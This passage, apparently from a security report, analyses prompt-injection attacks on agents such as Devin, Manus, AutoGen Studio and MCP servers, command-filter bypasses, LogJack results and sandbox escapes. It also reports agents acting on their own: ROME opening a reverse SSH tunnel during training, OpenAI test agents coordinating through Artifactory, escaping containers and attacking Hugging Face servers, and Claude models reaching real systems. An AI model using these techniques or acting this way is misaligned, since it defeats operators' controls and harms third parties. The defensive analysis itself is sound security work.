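Even a strict profile might leave parts of the original attack open. It could stop Devin from visiting an unknown web page, but not from reading planted text on a permitted site such as GitHub. The published address was on a domain belonging to Cognition, which suggests that the tunnel ran through the company's own servers. Profiles automatically permit the destinations Devin needs to work, and these might include those servers. An image in a chat normally loads in the user's browser, so the firewall on Devin's machine wouldn't stop the leak. Rehberger advised Cognition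 to restrict internet access by default and to stop the chat from displaying images from untrusted domains.

### The code editor inside Manus

Manus is a general-purpose agent that also works on its own cloud machine. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a similar port tool, which the agent could again use without approval. But a browser-based version of the code editor VS Code was already running on the machine, so the agent didn't have to start a server.

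The editor required a password, which Manus's machine stored in a configuration file that the agent could read. Rehberger planted instructions in a PDF and asked Manus to summarise it. Manus opened the editor's port to the internet, read the password, and then visited a URL on the attacker's server, with the password and the editor's public address included in the URL. Rehberger used them to log in.

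The editor gave Rehberger full control of the machine, including its documents, code, secrets and computing power, which was more than the file server on Devin's machine had given him. The password would have kept out a stranger who found the editor's address, but the agent could read the password and send it to that stranger.

Rehberger reported the attack to Manus on June 1, 2025, through the ordinary support address after finding no other channel. They exchanged messages, but when the post appeared it was still unclear whether the company would fix the individual weaknesses.

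### What the attackers could reach

Neither demonstration broke into the maker's internal systems. Cloudflare, which offers hosting for Devin's working machines, explains that Devin's agent loop runs in Cognition's service, while its commands run on a separate machine for each session. Rehberger compromised one of these session machines.

Manus gives each task its own virtual machine and tells users that actions there affect only that machine. It also says the machine may hold the user's uploaded files and access tokens for outside services. An attacker who copies a token can use it from anywhere, so isolating the machine doesn't contain all the damage.

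If the model's machine is connected to a company network, a tunnel from it could give an outsider a starting point for attacks on internal services. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger urged Cognition to tell customers not to connect Devin to such a network.

In July 2026 Cognition introduced Outposts, which let business customers run Devin's working machines on their own infrastructure. Cognition passes the network allowlist for these machines to the customer's software, but the customer has to enforce it by blocking everything else. If an administrator sets a mandatory profile but doesn't build that enforcement, the profile would block nothing on those machines.

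### Where a fix could break each chain

Both agents accepted instructions from outside text, had a tool that made a port public without approval, and could send the resulting address to the attacker. A fix at any of several points would have stopped the demonstrations:

| Link | Devin | Manus | Possible fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted text | A web page | A PDF | Better detection, which may still miss new attacks |
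| Program on the port | A file server that Devin started | An editor that was already running | For Manus, start the editor only when the user needs it |
| Publication | Port tool | Port tool | Require approval, or restrict who can visit |
| Login | None | A password in a readable file | Keep the password where the agent can't read it |
| Leak | An image in the chat | A visit to the attacker's site | Block images from unknown domains and restrict outgoing connections |

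Rehberger considers restricting visitors the most obvious practical defence for Manus. The port tool would accept connections only from a list of network addresses that the user had approved in advance. This would work even if the model followed every planted instruction and leaked the port's address and the password, provided that the model couldn't change the list.

Many tunnels instead rely on nobody knowing the address. Cloudflare, which also sells sandboxes for running agents' code, notes in *Preview URLs* that its quick tunnels have no authentication beyond a randomly generated address. That may be enough to stop strangers from guessing the address, but the agent disclosed it in both of Rehberger's demonstrations. For production use, Cloudflare recommends a different method, in which the customer's own code handles each request first.

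Microsoft's tunnelling service for developers has a safer default, because only the user who created a tunnel can connect to it. A planted instruction to leak the tunnel's address would gain an attacker little, since they would also need the user's login or a way to make the tunnel public. The agent therefore shouldn't have permission to make tunnels public.

Private tunnels protect only against misuse of the official port tool. An agent with a command line may be able to download another tunnelling program or connect directly to the attacker. Preventing this requires egress control, rules on which outside addresses the machine may contact. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a local sandbox for coding agents that blocks all outgoing TCP connections, the kind used for web traffic and most tunnels, unless a rule permits the destination. A rule that permits a public tunnel relay would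 let the agent open a tunnel through it.

### AutoJack, a page that reached a local service

Rehberger's attacks made a local service available on the internet. AutoJack, which Microsoft (2026) published on June 18, instead brought the attacker's code to the local service, which needed no public address because a browser on the same machine could already connect to it.

The target was AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for building teams of agents. A development version of AutoGen Studio could start MCP servers, the programs that give agents their tools. It accepted requests to do so over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that a web page and a server can exchange messages. Three weaknesses combined to let a web page run commands on the developer's computer:

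- **Trust in local pages:** The service was meant to accept connections only from pages on the same machine. It relied on the origin, a label in which a browser states what site a page came from.
- **No login check:** The general login code skipped the MCP connection because its designers expected the connection's own code to do the check. Nobody had written that check, so turning on a login for AutoGen Studio left this connection open.
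- **Commands from the caller:** The request named the program to start. AutoGen Studio ran whatever it named, without checking that the program was an MCP server.

Microsoft's researchers built a small agent that summarises web pages and ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio. A user gave the agent the address of a malicious page. The agent's browser loaded the page, a script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio, and the Windows calculator opened under the developer's account. A real attacker could have run other commands with the same permissions.

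The model only had to open the page, as a summarising agent should. The page's script then carried out the attack, so the model didn't have to follow a planted instruction or write a harmful tool call. Microsoft notes that its prompt-injection detector might catch text steering an agent to such a page, but can't intercept the script once the page loads. In the demonstration, the user supplied the address, so training the model to resist planted instructions would not have helped.

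Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness is incomplete. Microsoft argues that a page inherits the local machine's identity when an agent's browser loads it. But a browser normally reports the site a page came from, even if the browser is running locally, so a page from the attacker's site should have failed the check. The post doesn't explain this discrepancy. Its wider point, that an origin can't replace a login, holds either way, because the connecting program supplies the origin and a program other than a browser can supply any origin.

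### Who was exposed, and the repair

Few people could have been vulnerable to AutoJack, because the MCP connection never appeared in a version of AutoGen Studio on PyPI, the public registry most Python users install from. Only developers who built the software from its main GitHub branch during a certain period had it. One passage in the post describes the login gap as present in the released package, but Microsoft's researchers searched all 55 Python files in the current release and did not find the connection.

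The maintainers added a separate step in which AutoGen Studio's server stores the details of the program to start. The WebSocket request can refer to those details only by a session number, so a page can no longer put a command in the WebSocket's address. The maintainers also made the MCP connection go through the normal login code, but this helps only if the developer has turned on a login, which AutoGen Studio doesn't require.

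Microsoft also recommends an allowlist of programs that may be started as MCP servers, and a login for every sensitive local service. It suggests running the agent under a different user account, or in a container or virtual machine. A separate account limits what the attacker's commands can do, but programs under both accounts can usually connect to the same loopback address. A container or virtual machine normally has its own loopback address, so a page opened there couldn't reach AutoGen Studio on the developer's machine unless someone had connected the two.

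AutoJack affected a research prototype, but other local services also don't require a login. A browsing agent on the same machine can give outside web pages a route to those services, even if the firewall blocks every incoming connection.

### A tunnel with no attacker

An agent may also open a tunnel when no attacker is involved. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about an Alibaba agent model called ROME, describes this happening during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results.

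Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an outside break-in or a mistake in their rules for outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so they compared the times of the alerts with their records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code.

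In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control a remote machine, and it can also carry other connections. In a reverse tunnel, the machine inside the network makes the first connection, and the outside machine can then send traffic back through it. The researchers note that such a tunnel can bypass filters on incoming traffic. The tasks neither asked for nor required a tunnel or mining.

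The match between the alerts and the agent's logs is fairly good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic. Why the agent took those actions is less certain. The researchers call them "instrumental side effects" of training, but their account doesn't include the agent's commands, the number of episodes or the owner of the outside address. It also doesn't establish whether anyone used the tunnel to enter Alibaba's network.

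Alibaba's team responded by creating training examples in which the agent meets a security risk and chooses a safe action. This may make tunnels like this one rarer, but it leaves the decision with the model. A rule blocking connections to any address not on an approved list would have stopped this tunnel whatever the agent's reason for opening it, unless the outside address was on the list.

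## How do planted instructions reach an agent's command line?

Planted instructions reach an agent's command line through material the agent reads for its work, such as bug reports, error logs and source code. If the model follows them, the agent runs the attacker's command with a tool its developers gave it for running commands. In 2025 IBM's testers used a bug report to take control of the machine behind a proprietary coding assistant. Many agents check each command against a list before running it, but these lists usually miss some of the commands they are meant to stop.

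### Running commands is the job

A shell is a program that interprets typed commands and starts other programs. Coding agents use shells to build software, run tests and install packages, and agents that maintain servers use them to investigate and repair faults.

The hotel-search attack described earlier depended on a programming mistake that let a city name run as code. An attacker doesn't need such a mistake when the agent has a shell tool, because the tool is designed to run the commands the model chooses. The attacker only needs a way to influence the model to choose a harmful one.

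The command normally runs with all the permissions of the agent's account, which on a developer's laptop often include access to cloud credentials and server login keys.

A software project can include a rule file that tells coding agents about its conventions. In *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), researchers added an instruction to one of these files, and without asking for confirmation, GitHub Copilot ran a command that changed the user's shell settings.

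Newer agents have the same weakness. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that requires only that a user ask an agent to assess a third-party library's code. Companies often use agents for this kind of check because they don't yet trust the library. The attack ran unauthorized code in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### A bug report that opened a connection

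Eykholt and colleagues at IBM published the details of their two tests of proprietary agents in May 2026. The first agent helps developers fix bugs in software stored on GitHub, where users report bugs as "issues". When a developer puts a certain tag on an issue, the agent copies the project's code to its own server, reads the issue and its comments, and looks for the bug. It then posts a suggested fix and can also write the new code.

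The testers considered two kinds of attacker. A contributor can read the code and open issues but can't change anything, which on a public project describes almost anyone. An owner can also edit the code and apply the tag. A contributor's attack has to wait until an owner applies the tag, but the owner may have no idea that anything is wrong:

1. The contributor opens an issue that contains a plausible bug report and some hidden instructions.
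2. An owner reads the report and tags it.
3. The model reads the whole issue and calls the assistant's terminal tool with the attacker's command.
4. The tool checks the command against its lists and runs it.
5. The command opens a connection from the assistant's server to the testers' machine, and the testers use that connection to send more commands.

The owner can't see the instructions because GitHub displays a formatted version of each issue, and certain formatting hides text. The assistant reads the unformatted original, which includes the hidden text.

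The server's container still had access to internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of other projects that used the assistant. One issue could therefore have exposed those projects' code. An attacker with an owner's rights could more easily put a harmful script in the project and tell the assistant to run it.

Eykholt and colleagues had the assistant's source code, but they say this only saved time. Without it, an attacker could still learn from the detailed feedback the assistant posted even when an attack failed, and could practise on their own project before targeting a more valuable one. The test showed that the path existed, but the assistant used open models from 2025 and the paper gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably an attacker could use that path.

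The testers also found that a contributor could attack the project itself by reporting an invented error. When an issue's error message didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the message as correct, so an invented error could lead it to edit its own copy of the code to match. Those edits then influenced the repair it proposed, which might introduce a new vulnerability if an owner accepted it.

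### A platform that ran any Python

The second product let customers build chatbots from a library of ready-made tools and publish them at a randomly generated public address. Here the attacker was a customer with an ordinary account who wanted to get into the platform's own systems.

Two of the tools ran unrestricted Python on the platform's servers. One was an interpreter for code written by the model. The testers asked for code that would open a connection to them, and the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The other tool let customers supply their own Python and had a debugging page that ran it without involving the model, so the model could not have blocked this route by refusing dangerous requests.

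Both routes led to a container that could connect to any outside address. It held security certificates, the addresses of internal services and other information about the platform's systems. Files from one session remained in later ones, so one customer might have been able to read another's data. The testers describe these findings as possible starting points for a deeper attack but don't report carrying one out.

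The platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they regarded it as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before using a chatbot in production. But safeguards on one customer's chatbot don't stop another customer from attacking the shared platform.

### What the developers had relied on

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protections they had put in place. The answers rested on three assumptions:

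- **Approval:** The GitHub assistant's team said that a user who tags an issue consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But the owner had seen only the visible part of the issue.
- **Command lists:** The same team relied on lists of permitted and forbidden commands. Some permitted commands could start other programs, including forbidden ones.
- **Existing cloud security:** The developers expected the monitoring that protected their other applications to catch an attack. It raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address.

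The paper is inconsistent about whether the tool checks commands on its permitted list for banned options. The attack worked whichever description is correct.

### Why command filters fail

A command filter checks the text of a command, but the shell can change that text before running it. For example, when a user types `ls $HOME`, the shell replaces `$HOME` with the location of the user's home folder, then runs `ls` to list the files there. The shell makes several other kinds of changes too, so the command that runs may differ from the one the filter approved.

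Even if the filter could predict those changes, it would still need to account for what each program can do. Many everyday utilities have options that start another program or write a file. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes how the security company's researchers used such options against three popular, unnamed agents. In each case, a single prompt made the agent run code without the human approval it was supposed to require.

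The first agent permitted a broad list of programs and didn't check their options. The second blocked the best-known dangerous options, but the researchers found others and combined them. In the third, the model supplied only a search term, and the agent's own code built the command. The search program then treated the term as an option, much as Python had treated the city in the hotel search as code.

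The fix for the third agent resembles a prepared statement. It uses a separator, which many programs accept, to make the program treat everything after it as plain values. Trail of Bits considers building commands this way much safer than relying on a list of permitted programs, though less safe than using a sandbox.

Allowlists worked better than blocklists in several earlier cases, but an allowlist of program names is too coarse. Listing a program permits everything it can do, and popular developer tools can do a great deal.

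Blocklists do badly too. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 blocklists that developers wrote for their agents and published on GitHub. They had a model suggest other commands that might do what a list was meant to prevent, then ran those commands in a sandbox and compared their effects on files. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists missed at least one equivalent command. Completing a list would take an average of 217 additions.

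Chen and Lin inferred each author's purpose from the commands on the list. Some authors may only have wanted to prevent common accidents, and an incomplete list can still do that. It offers much less protection against an attacker, who can read a published list and look for what it omits. The study covered only commands that affect files, so it did not measure the lists' weaknesses against network commands.

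### Ten of eleven open-source agents

*GuardFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI on June 30, 2026, examines how eleven popular open-source agents control their shells and reports that attackers could exploit ten of them.

The researchers first gave test commands directly to each agent's filter, if it had one. They then ran the agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and planted instructions in material such as documentation and build files. A marker file on the machine showed whether a harmful command had run.

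| How the agent controls commands | Agents | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares the raw text with forbidden patterns | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Opencode's filter missed all 16 test commands and Goose's missed 22 of 23 |
| Splits the command into parts before comparing | Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | Cline's filter missed 2 of 13 and Roo Code's missed 4 of 18 |
| Asks the user and has no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Nothing checks commands once automatic approval is on |
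| Runs commands in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Commands run on the user's machine if the user chooses local mode |

The figure of ten combines several kinds of failure. Only five of the agents had a filter that misjudged commands, and the two with containers were protected by default.

Adversa AI states that a complete attack also has two preconditions. First, the model must follow the planted instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful commands when the researchers asked for them directly, but often issued the same commands when they appeared to be a routine part of building the software. Second, the user must have turned on automatic execution or turned off the container, although in one agent a settings file inside a malicious project could turn on automatic execution without the user's knowledge. Adversa AI argues that both settings are common in automated build systems, where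 nobody is present to approve anything, but it doesn't measure how common.

The eleventh agent, Continue, parses commands roughly as the shell does. It checks commands nested inside other commands and prompts the user whenever it can't determine what a command will become. None of 24 attacks got past it unnoticed in its default mode. In the automatic mode of its command-line version, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, because that mode skips the prompts.

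Adversa AI calls Continue's design the only sound one for an agent working directly on a developer's machine. This seems too generous, since Adversa AI's own report lists dangerous commands that the design can still miss. The design also interrupts users over many harmless commands, which gives them a reason to switch to the automatic mode. Trail of Bits instead recommends a sandbox as the main protection, but Adversa AI objects that a sandbox helps little when the valuable files and credentials have to be inside it.

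### Instructions in cloud logs

An attacker may be able to reach a company's agent without access to the company's code or documents. Suppose the ticket shop uses an agent to investigate faults on its servers. If a customer enters text that causes an error, the application may copy that text into the error log, which the agent reads when someone asks it what went wrong.

In *LogJack*, Harsh Shah (2026) tested how models respond to instructions planted in logs. The benchmark has 42 texts, mostly log entries or error reports, stored in real Amazon cloud services. Thirty-two contain an attack, often a command presented as the official fix for the fault. The other ten are harmless controls, some of which mention repairs already made.

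Shah gave eight models tools for reading the logs and running commands, then tested each text five times under three system prompts. The ordinary prompt allowed the model to investigate and fix problems. The second added an instruction to report findings without applying any fixes, and the third included an instruction to carry out fixes directly. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran.

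The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model issued a dangerous command. The first two columns count only trials in which the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

| Model | Planted command, ordinary prompt | Planted command, told not to apply fixes | Any dangerous command, ordinary prompt | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
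| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 30.0 | 99.4 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 1.9 | 88.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 0 | 62.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 0.6 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 0 | 57.5 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 0 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 15.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 |

The models issued the planted command much less often when told not to apply fixes. Seven of the eight did so in fewer than 2% of trials, though Llama still did so in 30%. But this instruction also stops the agent from making repairs, which may be why the shop installed the agent. An agent that only needs to report could do without the command tool, and then no planted text could make it run a command.

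A model that doesn't issue the planted command in full can still issue a dangerous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and in none of the trials with harmless logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Claude Opus 4.6's results are harder to interpret because it issued dangerous commands slightly more often on the harmless logs than on the attacks.

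Microsoft's commercial filter for detecting prompt injection caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same instructions when they appeared outside a log. Shah thinks the timestamps and error codes around an instruction make it look like normal technical text.

The results are less precise than they appear. Shah calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 by treating its 160 trials as independent. But the trials used 32 texts, each repeated five times, and a model is likely to respond similarly to the same text each time. If only the 32 texts were independent observations, the upper limit would be about 11%.

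Shah also wrote all the attacks by hand and used text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous, without checking how accurate those patterns were. The test agent could issue any command, while a company's agent may have tighter limits. Several of the models were old when Shah ran the tests in April 2026.

Tests on commercial coding agents suggest the problem isn't limited to Shah's setup. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports on work by the company Tenet Security involving Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key for submitting error reports, so an outsider can submit a false report with instructions for "fixing" the error. When a developer asks an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent reads the false report too.

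Tenet reported an 85% success rate in tests on more than 100 real targets, with agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster doesn't explain how Tenet chose the targets. Tenet also found usable keys for 2,388 organisations. An attacker could submit a report to any of these, but the figure doesn't measure how many have agents that would obey it.

According to Tenet, the agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. To follow that instruction, a model first has to recognise which data is untrusted, and a false error report looks much like a real one. Shah's second prompt succeeded with "do not apply fixes", which a model can follow without judging where a fix came from.

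Another approach is to clean the logs before the agent reads them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which false monitoring data led agents to compromise the server clusters they managed. Cleaning the data with a method that accounted for its structure blocked those attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

### A tool server with no open port

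Planted text can also reach programs that don't accept network connections. An application can start an MCP tool server on the user's machine and exchange messages with it directly, without a network port. An outsider can't connect to such a server but may still be able to exploit a flaw in it, because the model reads outsiders' text and writes the tool calls that the server runs.

CVE-2025-5277 was a flaw of this kind in aws-mcp-server, which lets a model manage Amazon cloud services by running Amazon's command-line program. The server is a community project by a developer called alexei-led, according to GCVE (2025). It checked that each command began with the name of Amazon's program, but didn't reliably prevent a second command from following the first.

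*Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), from the security company Snyk, demonstrates an attack through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers put a comment in a source file instructing the model to add a second command whenever it used the Amazon tool, and not to mention this to the user.

A developer who had downloaded the project and referred the agent to that file could later ask for a list of their cloud storage. The model requested the list and added the extra command, which the server ran on the developer's machine. Cursor first asked the developer to approve the model's request, but it began with what the developer wanted, and Snyk expects most people would accept it.

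The planted instruction worked only if the developer pointed the agent to the file containing it; just downloading the project was not enough. Developers routinely point agents to files they want to change, but an attacker would have to guess which file they would choose.

NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail* (2025) lists a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Snyk, which discovered the flaw, assigned that score, and NVD, the US government's database, had not added its own. Snyk reported the flaw on April 8, 2025, and alexei-led partly fixed it two days later, then finished the fix after Snyk pointed out what remained. Versions 1.3.0 and later are not affected.

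In Snyk's second demonstration, a chat agent had two tools. One fetched web pages, and the other was Markdownify, the document converter mentioned earlier, which could read any file its server process could. The agent opened a page containing planted text. The model then used Markdownify to read a file on the machine, put the contents into a web address on the attacker's server, and fetched that address. The agent never asked for approval. Markdownify's maintainer accepted Snyk's fixes in May 2025, but any agent that can both read private files and contact outside addresses could leak data this way, even if both tools work as designed.

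A later report on the Amazon tool server, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), describes a flaw in how the server handled its list of permitted commands and gives it a severity score of 9.8. The project had rejected the report in December 2025.

The project has since stopped filtering commands. alexei-led's *Security Architecture* explains that attackers can get around pattern matching, that some commands bypassed the filter, and that the rules were hard to keep up to date. The server now relies on the permissions of the user's Amazon account and runs commands in a sandbox or container. Zero Day Initiative names no affected versions, so it's unclear whether this change fixed the flaw it reported.

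Like the read-only database account described earlier, these permissions apply however the command is written. But the document also assumes that whoever uses the server is the trusted person who set it up. That assumption held in Snyk's attack, where the developer was trustworthy and the instruction came from a file someone else had written.

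## When does a sandbox fail to contain the code?

A sandbox often fails because of something its operator has connected to it, such as a function that copies files in and out, a stored password or a service that can reach the internet. In Microsoft's CVE-2026-25592, the isolation worked as designed, but a model could write a file onto the machine outside the sandbox. The isolation itself can also fail. In a 2026 benchmark of containers with deliberate weaknesses, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks.

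### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

Sandboxed code always shares something with the real machine it runs on. The main differences between sandboxes concern the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network. Programs request this access from the kernel through system calls.

| Kind of sandbox | How it separates the code | What the code still shares with the host |
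| --- | --- | --- |
| Language restrictions | A filter or cut-down interpreter limits what the code can do | Often the application's own process, including its memory and passwords |
| Container | The kernel shows the code only certain files, processes and network connections | The whole kernel |
| Container with a filtered kernel interface | A program such as gVisor handles most system calls itself | A small part of the kernel |
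| Small virtual machine (microVM) | The code gets its own kernel on simulated hardware | The physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |

Language restrictions are the weakest of these. Semantic Kernel's filter checks and CrewAI's fallback were both language restrictions, and nothing else stopped code that got past them.

An ordinary container is stronger, but a flaw in the kernel it shares with the host machine may let the code out. A careless setting can too, for example by giving the container control of the software that manages all the containers on the machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a standard container is generally not a strong enough boundary by itself. The centre recommends a virtual machine as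 the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

Large companies that run models for others typically use microVMs or gVisor, according to Marchand and colleagues. Many open-source agents and developer tools still use ordinary Docker containers because these are fast and compatible with most software.

### The code sandbox behind ChatGPT

ChatGPT's data-analysis feature used Docker containers when the security company Trend Micro examined it in 2024. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* explains that ChatGPT started a container when a conversation needed to run code or receive a file. A small web server inside the container received the user's files and the model's Python code from ChatGPT's main servers, ran the code, and sent back the results. OpenAI may have changed this design since.

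ChatGPT's Canvas feature instead used WebAssembly, a format that lets a browser run code with restricted access to files. That code runs on the user's device, so an escape would threaten the user's computer more than OpenAI's servers.

Park found that an attacker could do harm without leaving the container. A planted instruction could make the model start a background program that changed the links in every document the user uploaded afterwards. The program stopped when the session ended, but a session could last several hours, long enough for the user to download the altered documents and send them to colleagues.

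The web server was also part of the boundary, because it handled data from both sides. In June 2024, Trend Micro's researchers uploaded a spreadsheet containing a link that caused an error the server mishandled. A patch fixed this in December 2024. Park recommends checking data in both directions and limiting background programs, file access and internet connections.

### A download function that the model could call

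Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's agent framework, has a plugin that runs Python in a cloud sandbox with its own file system. The agent runs on another machine, the host. One helper function on the host uploads files to the sandbox, and another downloads files from it.

Developers were supposed to call the download function from their own code. In the framework's .NET version, however, someone had marked it with a label that offers a function to the model as a tool. The model could therefore choose both the file to download and where on the host to save it. Microsoft describes how an attacker could have used this:

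1. A planted instruction makes the model run code that creates a harmful script inside the sandbox. The script can't affect the host from there.
2. Another instruction makes the model call the download function and supply a location on the host.
3. The function fetches the script and saves it there, because it doesn't check the location.
4. The host runs the script. In Microsoft's example, the location was a folder whose programs Windows starts automatically, so the script ran the next time the user signed in.

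A trusted program on the host took the file from the sandbox and saved it to the location the model had specified. The sandboxed code never broke out, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in the sandbox. This is another confused deputy attack, and a stronger sandbox, even a separate virtual machine, would not have stopped it.

A similar flaw worked in the opposite direction. In both the Python and .NET versions, the upload function accepted any file on the host, so a planted instruction could have copied the host's login keys into the sandbox, where code could have read them.

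Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-25592 in version 1.71.0 of the .NET package by removing the label, so the model can no longer call the download function. Developers can still call the function themselves, but it now works out the file's full location and checks it against a list of permitted folders. Microsoft added similar protection for uploads, but developers have to turn it on.

### Five causes of failure

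The cases so far suggest five causes, only one of which is a weakness in the isolation:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A helper function crosses the boundary | Semantic Kernel's download function | Hide it from the model and restrict the files it can handle |
| The sandbox holds credentials | The agents on Amazon's AgentCore, which could obtain keys to other agents | Keep credentials outside, or limit what they permit |
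| The code can contact outside addresses | The chatbot platform that IBM tested | Block outgoing connections by default |
| Sessions share storage | The same platform, where files remained for later sessions | Give each session its own storage and delete it afterwards |
| The isolation is faulty or badly configured | A container that controls the host's container software | Correct the settings, install updates and add a virtual machine |

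These causes often occur together. For example, stolen credentials are more useful to an attacker if the sandbox can send them out, and shared storage can carry information out of a sandbox that has no internet access.

### The package server in OpenAI's test environment

Nearly all these causes contributed to an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models broke out of the test environment while looking for answers, with no outside attacker involved.

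The test containers had no direct internet access. They could install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package server, which could connect to the internet to fetch packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many containers used the same Artifactory credential.

On May 12, an agent in a training run left a file on Artifactory asking other agents for missing data. Agents in separate runs found such notes and replied, using the server as a message board. On May 26, agents used an SSRF flaw to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. They later gained administrator access, and their heavy use made the server unavailable on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new runs, rebuilt the server and resumed testing.

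The agents regained internet access through Artifactory on July 8. The next day, one of them gained full control of the virtual machine around its container. A second agent did the same and then tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. Over the following days, agents ran code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions to their test tasks.

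The order of events suggests that a stronger container would not have been enough. Agents reached the internet through Artifactory in May and again on July 8, before the first reported escape into a virtual machine. They had to find flaws in Artifactory to do this, but Artifactory is a supporting service, not part of the isolation around the code.

OpenAI also missed some early warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders responsible for the security response that began on July 5 didn't understand its significance. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning for open ports, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI didn't connect the activity to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20.

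OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It is adding two independent layers of network restrictions, one around each sandbox and one around the wider cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact.

In some other tests, a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open, so the models didn't have to break out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems from a test environment run by another company, Irregular. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access.

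Anthropic missed some transcripts in its first search and later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. OpenAI reported that its models had attacked a real website from a misconfigured Irregular environment, also without a sophisticated escape. Checking for an open connection before each test could have prevented these incidents but would not have revealed the route through Artifactory.

### How well models escape from containers

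Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well language models can escape containers. Each of its 18 tasks uses a container with a known weakness, such as careless settings, outdated container software or a kernel flaw. The model gets a command line inside the container and has to read a secret file outside it. The model is told to escape but not which weakness is present.

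The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine and placed the secret file in that machine, so a model that escaped its container to reach the file was still inside the virtual machine. Models found four unintended ways out of the container, some of which used default login credentials that the researchers had left in the virtual machine.

Each model usually made five attempts at each task, or about 90 in all. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. For the four newer models, this share is calculated from the reported number of failures, assuming each model made exactly 90 attempts.

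| Model | Successful attempts | Limit per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 84% | 100 million tokens |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | about 67% | 100 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 66% | 100 million tokens |
| GPT-5.5 | about 64% | 100 million tokens |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 2.5 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 2.5 million tokens |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 2.5 million tokens |
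| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 2.5 million tokens |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 2.5 million tokens |

In the first round, the largest models did well on tasks that a security professional could probably solve in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium difficulty, and no model solved any of the harder tasks. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest tasks would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

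Within about two months of the paper's first publication, Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, typically because the model's attack had crashed it. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in practice it would end the attack and might alert the operator.

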